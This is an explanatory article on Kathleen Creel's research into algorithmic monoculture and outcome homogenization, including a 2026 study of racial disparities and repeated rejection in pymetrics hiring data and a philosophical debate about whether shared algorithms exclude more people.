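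Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and ten are well qualified. One program finds all ten except Juan, and another finds all ten except Alice. Each makes one mistake in a thousand, so an employer has no reason to prefer either. If ten employers all pick the first program, Juan never gets an interview. If each employer tosses a coin to choose between the two, his chance of being rejected by all ten falls to 1 in 1,024. Alice will now miss some interviews, and the employers will make as many mistakes as before, but the mistakes won't all affect the same person.

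### Picking on the same person

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested the still unproven idea that algorithms with shared parts fail the same people. They presented the results at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The results are early evidence, since the experiments used standard research datasets and did not involve actual employers.

The five authors had also contributed to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report with more than a hundred authors, so it's hard to say what Creel contributed. Foundation models are trained on broad data, and people can adapt them to many tasks. If a whole field builds on a few of them, their faults could turn up throughout the field.

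Bommasani and colleagues introduced the term outcome homogenization for the tendency of the same people to get bad results from every system. They measure it as a ratio:

$$H = \frac{\text{share of people whom every system fails}}{\text{product of the systems' failure rates}}$$

The denominator is the rate expected by chance, so a score of 1 means no homogenization. The ten identical employers who reject half of their applicants would score $\frac{1}{2} \div \frac{1}{1024} = 512$. If they rejected 90%, they would score only about 2.6, so it's risky to compare scores from settings with very different failure rates.

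The ratio measures whether systems misjudge the same individuals, which a comparison of groups can miss. Suppose two systems judge four people, and both get the same two wrong. Each system misjudges half of the people, so if their errors were independent, we would expect both to misjudge a quarter of the people. Instead both misjudge half, so the ratio is 2. But if the four people form two groups of two, with one misjudged person in each, both systems have the same error rate for each group, and a comparison of the groups will show no difference.

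In the first experiments, the researchers trained programs to predict several things about the same person. With US census records, the programs predicted whether someone had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. The researchers compared training all three programs on the same people's records with training each on its own random sample of the same size. They also used German credit records and the records of 21,790 law students, and tried four types of model.

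Programs that shared their training records generally failed the same people more often, even though they made about as many mistakes overall as programs that didn't. In some cases, however, training on separate samples produced as much homogenization or more. In the census data, scores for racial groups stayed near 1 while scores for individuals were higher, so an audit by race would have missed most of the effect. A failure in these experiments was only a wrong prediction, such as labelling an insured person uninsured, which is quite different from ten employers reading the same résumé.

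The experiments with foundation models gave mixed results. The researchers trained programs to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They trained some from scratch and built others on CLIP, a foundation model from OpenAI, either leaving CLIP unchanged under a simple classifier or retraining all of its weights. They expected the most homogenization where programs shared the most, but it was highest among the programs trained from scratch. They guessed that these programs had learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much larger training data had prevented this in the others. As expected, among the programs built on CLIP, homogenization was higher when CLIP was left unchanged than when it was retrained, and the same was true of the language model RoBERTa.

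The scores are also unstable when very few people are failed by every system. The researchers started with four celebrity tasks, but no one in the photographs was misjudged on all four, so they dropped the tasks on glasses and neckties.

Even a high score in real hiring wouldn't prove that anyone had done wrong. Bommasani and colleagues give the example that every law firm may justly reject applicants who haven't passed the bar exam. They think homogenization is worst when it shuts people out of work, education or credit altogether, because those people can no longer take part in society as equals, an idea that comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson.

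Researchers could measure homogenization in hiring without looking inside the software, because the ratio can be calculated from the decisions alone. The opacity that Creel had studied at Pittsburgh is therefore less of an obstacle here. But the researchers would have to know which applications to different companies came from the same person, and her CS107 students had learned to see linking records in that way as a threat to privacy. When Creel left Stanford in 2022, she was already working with computer scientists and a labour economist to find out whether real hiring systems reject the same people. A hiring study returned to that question in 2026.

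## What did she do at Northeastern, and where is she now?

Creel was an assistant professor at Northeastern University in Boston from 2022 to 2026, with a joint appointment in the Department of Philosophy and Religion and the Khoury College of Computer Sciences. Much of her research there continued the work on algorithmic monoculture she had done before and during her time at Stanford. In 2026 she and her co-authors published a test of the idea on real job applications.

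### One job in two colleges

The joint appointment brought a good deal of committee work. According to her curriculum vitae, Creel was on three hiring committees at once in the winter of 2023–24: one for an AI specialist at Khoury, one for a post in ethics, values and design, and one for a post in technology and social power.

She taught mostly philosophy. In her first year she taught a new course called Knowledge in a Digital World twice, to 38 students and then to 39. She also taught a philosophy of science course to ten students that year. She gave a guest lecture in a course on computer science research.

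She combined the two subjects most fully in a summer school on the ethics of AI and data, which she organised with the philosophers John Basl and Ron Sandler. The National Science Foundation supported it with a $300,000 grant running from 2022 to 2025. In 2023 the school lasted nine weeks and had 12 graduate students. Creel, who had taught ethics to programmers at Stanford, taught it with Basl and created a lab to teach the philosophy students programming. The students finished with a project on large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

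### Research and awards, 2023–2025

Creel's Stanford experiments on monoculture had used research datasets. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues studied commercial systems already in use. They found that some people got a wrong result from every system available.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023), which Creel wrote with three co-authors, describes a better arrangement in which no set of algorithms would severely limit anyone's access to opportunity, so people could pursue many different kinds of life. Her co-authors' laboratory summarised the priority as relieving severe bottlenecks, where AI decisions may shut the same people out of important opportunities (MIT LIDS, *LIDS researchers win best paper award at ACM FAcct*, 2024). The paper won a best paper award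 in 2024 at FAccT, the fairness conference where Creel had presented her work with Hellman (ACM FAccT, *List of accepted papers*).

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), Jain, Creel and Wilson argued for allocating a good partly by chance when there isn't enough for everyone with a claim to it. Their 2025 follow-up, written with Margaret Wang, concerns the Rashomon set, a collection of models that are about equally accurate but disagree about individuals. They argued that the set can leave out many equally good ways of sharing a resource, which limits how well switching between its models can spread rejections around.

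Creel also co-wrote papers on the ethics of AI in medical imaging and on how similar pricing algorithms can reduce competition. The International Association for Computing and Philosophy gave her its 2023 Herbert A. Simon Award, which is for early-career scholars likely to reshape debates in the field. She gave the award's keynote lecture in Prague that summer. The award announcement mentions her argument that doctors should consider a patient's values when deciding how high a computed risk must be before they act on it.

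Her CV also lists her as an adviser to AdeptID, a hiring-software start-up that was building her research into its system for recommending candidates. The role connected her to the industry she was studying, although the hiring study used a different company's software.

### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined what happened to people whose applications to different employers all went through one software company, pymetrics. Creel, Rishi Bommasani and the economist Sarah Bana contributed equally to the research. Pymetrics supplied the records and could ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but it could not veto their findings.

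The paper covers 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Published accounts round these totals differently.

Pymetrics assesses applicants by how they play 12 or 16 short online games, rather than by their résumés. The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, the company trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and in the version the researchers analysed, a score above 0.5 means "recommend".

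On average, 41.8% of applicants did not get a recommendation. The researchers treat this as a rejection because positions received 2,404 applications on average, and recruiters were unlikely to read those without a recommendation.

### Checking each job separately

US guidelines on employment discrimination use a rule of thumb for adverse impact, a warning sign that a hiring process may be discriminating. It compares a group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group:

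$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

A ratio under 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant. Across all the pymetrics applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, the most-selected group. The ratio is about 0.90, which is above the threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reached the same conclusion from pooled figures.

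Pooling can hide a problem, however. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for a warehouse job, and the same numbers apply for a finance job. The warehouse model recommends 60 Black and 50 white applicants, and the finance model recommends 35 Black and 50 white applicants. Across both jobs, 95 Black and 100 white applicants are recommended, so the pooled ratio is 0.95, even though the ratio for the finance job alone is 0.7.

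Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately, leaving out those with too little information about race. They also applied a statistical correction, because hundreds of tests will produce some positive results by chance.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
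| The group's applications to those positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| People in the group who applied to at least one | 36,921 (30.70%) | 105,118 (18.53%) |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the top rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The 26% and 15% in the third row are shares of applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, incorrectly gives them as shares of applicants.

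About 62% of applicants didn't report belonging to any of the four racial groups in the study. The researchers think their totals are too low, since some of those people must also have applied to the positions with adverse impact. That seems right, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race differ from those who didn't.

It isn't clear where the disparities come from. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model, and the games include no questions about race. Bana guessed in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that some behaviour in the games works as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and she said risk may look very different to someone living in poverty. The models also learn from a company's existing staff, who may not be very diverse. But she said the study provides no causal evidence.

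### How often does every position reject the same person?

For this part of the study, the researchers needed to know how many people would get nothing but rejections if each position decided independently. If someone applies to $k$ positions, and position $j$ recommends a share $s_j$ of its applicants, the chance of $k$ rejections is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-s_j)$$

They calculated this for the positions each person had chosen, averaged the results and compared them with what happened. More people than expected were turned down everywhere they applied, regardless of the number of applications. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. For a rough comparison, if every position rejected half its applicants independently, the figures would be about 6% and 0.1%.

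The result for ten applications is less reliable than the result for four. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so 4% is about 21 people, whereas 35,712 people applied to four. About 84% of the applicants in the study applied to only one pymetrics position, so their results can't be used to measure repeated rejection.

One cause of the repetition was that employers sometimes shared a model, so anyone who applied to two employers with the same model got the same score twice. The researchers found 42 shared models, but few applicants were scored by the same one at different companies. More often, different models scored the same gameplay, because pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for up to 330 days.

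Some people may also have applied for jobs that didn't suit them. To explore this, the researchers had pymetrics run its models on a random sample of applicants, including models for jobs they had never applied for. This produced results for 939 people and 495 models. Every person got at least 52 recommendations.

Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. They limited each person to models that had evaluated some of the same applicants as the models that person had actually faced, about 145 models on average. People then needed 25 applications to bring the chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

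None of this shows that the rejections were mistakes. If some applicants were weaker candidates for many jobs, even employers deciding independently would tend to reject the same people. The researchers acknowledge that they had no outside measure of applicants' ability or of how well the models predicted success at work.

For a comparison outside pymetrics, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters had sent about 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants rejected by every company they applied to was close to what you would expect if the companies decided independently. Bommasani's team takes this as a sign that the excess of such rejections in their own data may be distinctive of screening by a single vendor.

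The comparison seems weaker than it first appears. Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, apart from the characteristics they were studying, such as race and age. Even employers with identical standards would have had little reason to favor the same applicants. The pymetrics applicants were real people who differed in many ways, so we should expect some extra agreement about them whether or not employers shared a vendor.

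Creel told Smith that she and her colleagues had previously only speculated that a shared vendor could keep some people from getting any interviews, and that this study was the first to show the effect in real hiring data. The study does show that one vendor's models repeatedly rejected some people. But the records end with the recommendation, so they don't show who got an interview.

### What the researchers want changed

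Adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The study also provides little evidence about other vendors, especially those that screen résumés. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*).

Bommasani and colleagues make four recommendations:

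- Auditors and regulators should measure adverse impact for each position. New York City requires audits of hiring algorithms, but its official example appears to merge data from different jobs and employers.
- Government agencies should look for people whom every employer rejects. The reports that US employers file now are anonymous totals, so nobody can follow one person across companies. Agencies could try to get vendors' records instead.
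- Agencies should also monitor how many employers depend on the same vendor. Besides repeating rejections, a dominant vendor could hold up hiring at thousands of employers if its service failed.
- Legislators should consider making vendors give researchers access to their systems, as the European Union does with very large online platforms.

The last of these may matter most for future research. Pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, and the researchers admit that their findings may discourage other companies from doing the same.

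### Would varied algorithms exclude fewer people?

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), the philosopher Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan doubt that monoculture leaves more people without work. They thank Creel for her comments on the paper. Raghavan helped introduce the idea of algorithmic monoculture in 2021 and was one of Creel's co-authors on pricing.

In their example, 100 candidates apply to 90 firms with one job each. If all the firms use the same algorithm to rank candidates, the first firm hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on until ten people are left without jobs. So even when firms share an algorithm, a candidate rejected by one can be hired by another. If each firm uses its own algorithm, ten people are still left, though probably not the same ten.

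Creel's objection, however, is about who gets considered. In an unpublished paper that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, she counts people as having a chance at a job only if their score guarantees that a human will look at their application. She argues that people whom a shared algorithm shuts out could reasonably object to the whole system if a cheap alternative, such as adding some randomness, would shut out fewer. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the start of the season. They also think getting past the screening does people little good if they don't get the job, particularly if they never learn that they got past it.

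The disagreement depends partly on whether the number of places is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, varied algorithms would exclude fewer people, but they say that this amounts to imagining more jobs. In the hiring data, Pymetrics did use a fixed score, but it used it to decide whom to recommend, and the number of recommendations is not fixed.

Suppose two employers have one job each and the same 100 applicants, and each employer's software recommends half of them. If the employers use the same model, 50 people pass both screens and 50 pass neither. If they use independent models, about 75 people pass at least one. Two people get jobs in either case. So Creel and her critics Hedden and Raghavan can both be right, because monoculture can reduce the number of people who get considered without reducing the number who get hired. The pymetrics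 records don't include hires, so they can't be used to test the claim about jobs.

The data also give reason to doubt Hedden and Raghavan's generalisation from an extreme case, in which algorithms make the entire hiring decision. They reason that if this case is fairly harmless, milder ones probably are too. But a pymetrics-style screen is a milder case with a fixed cut-off, which their extreme case doesn't have.

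They also aren't worried that a shared system might stop people from improving their chances after a rejection. They say this objection assumes an unrealistic algorithm that looks only at things people can't change. Pymetrics didn't work that way, but it reused old game results, so an applicant could go most of a year without a fresh attempt.

Other points favour Hedden and Raghavan. Everyone in the simulation got a recommendation from some model, even though one company had built all the models. And the study has no data on the same applicants facing a variety of vendors, so it can't show that variety would have helped them.

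Hedden and Raghavan find a different objection more persuasive, that monoculture wastes information. Independent algorithms can detect different strengths, and firms that use them try out unfamiliar candidates more often. In simulations, firms with independent estimates hired better people than firms that shared a single estimate of the same quality. Firms did better still when they shared an algorithm that combined all the estimates, though Hedden and Raghavan doubt that one would be easy to build.

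### The move to Michigan

Creel left Northeastern in the summer of 2026. In July, the University of Michigan's *Summary of Personnel Actions* (2026) recommended that the Regents, the university's governing board, approve her appointment as an associate professor of philosophy with tenure from 25 August. Daily Nous later confirmed that she started on that date.

The same entry lists her as an associate professor, without tenure, in the Weinberg Institute for Cognitive Science, so her permanent post is in philosophy. Cognitive science studies the mind using psychology, linguistics, philosophy and computing. She again has a joint appointment, but this time both parts are in the College of Literature, Science, and the Arts, and neither is in a computer science department.
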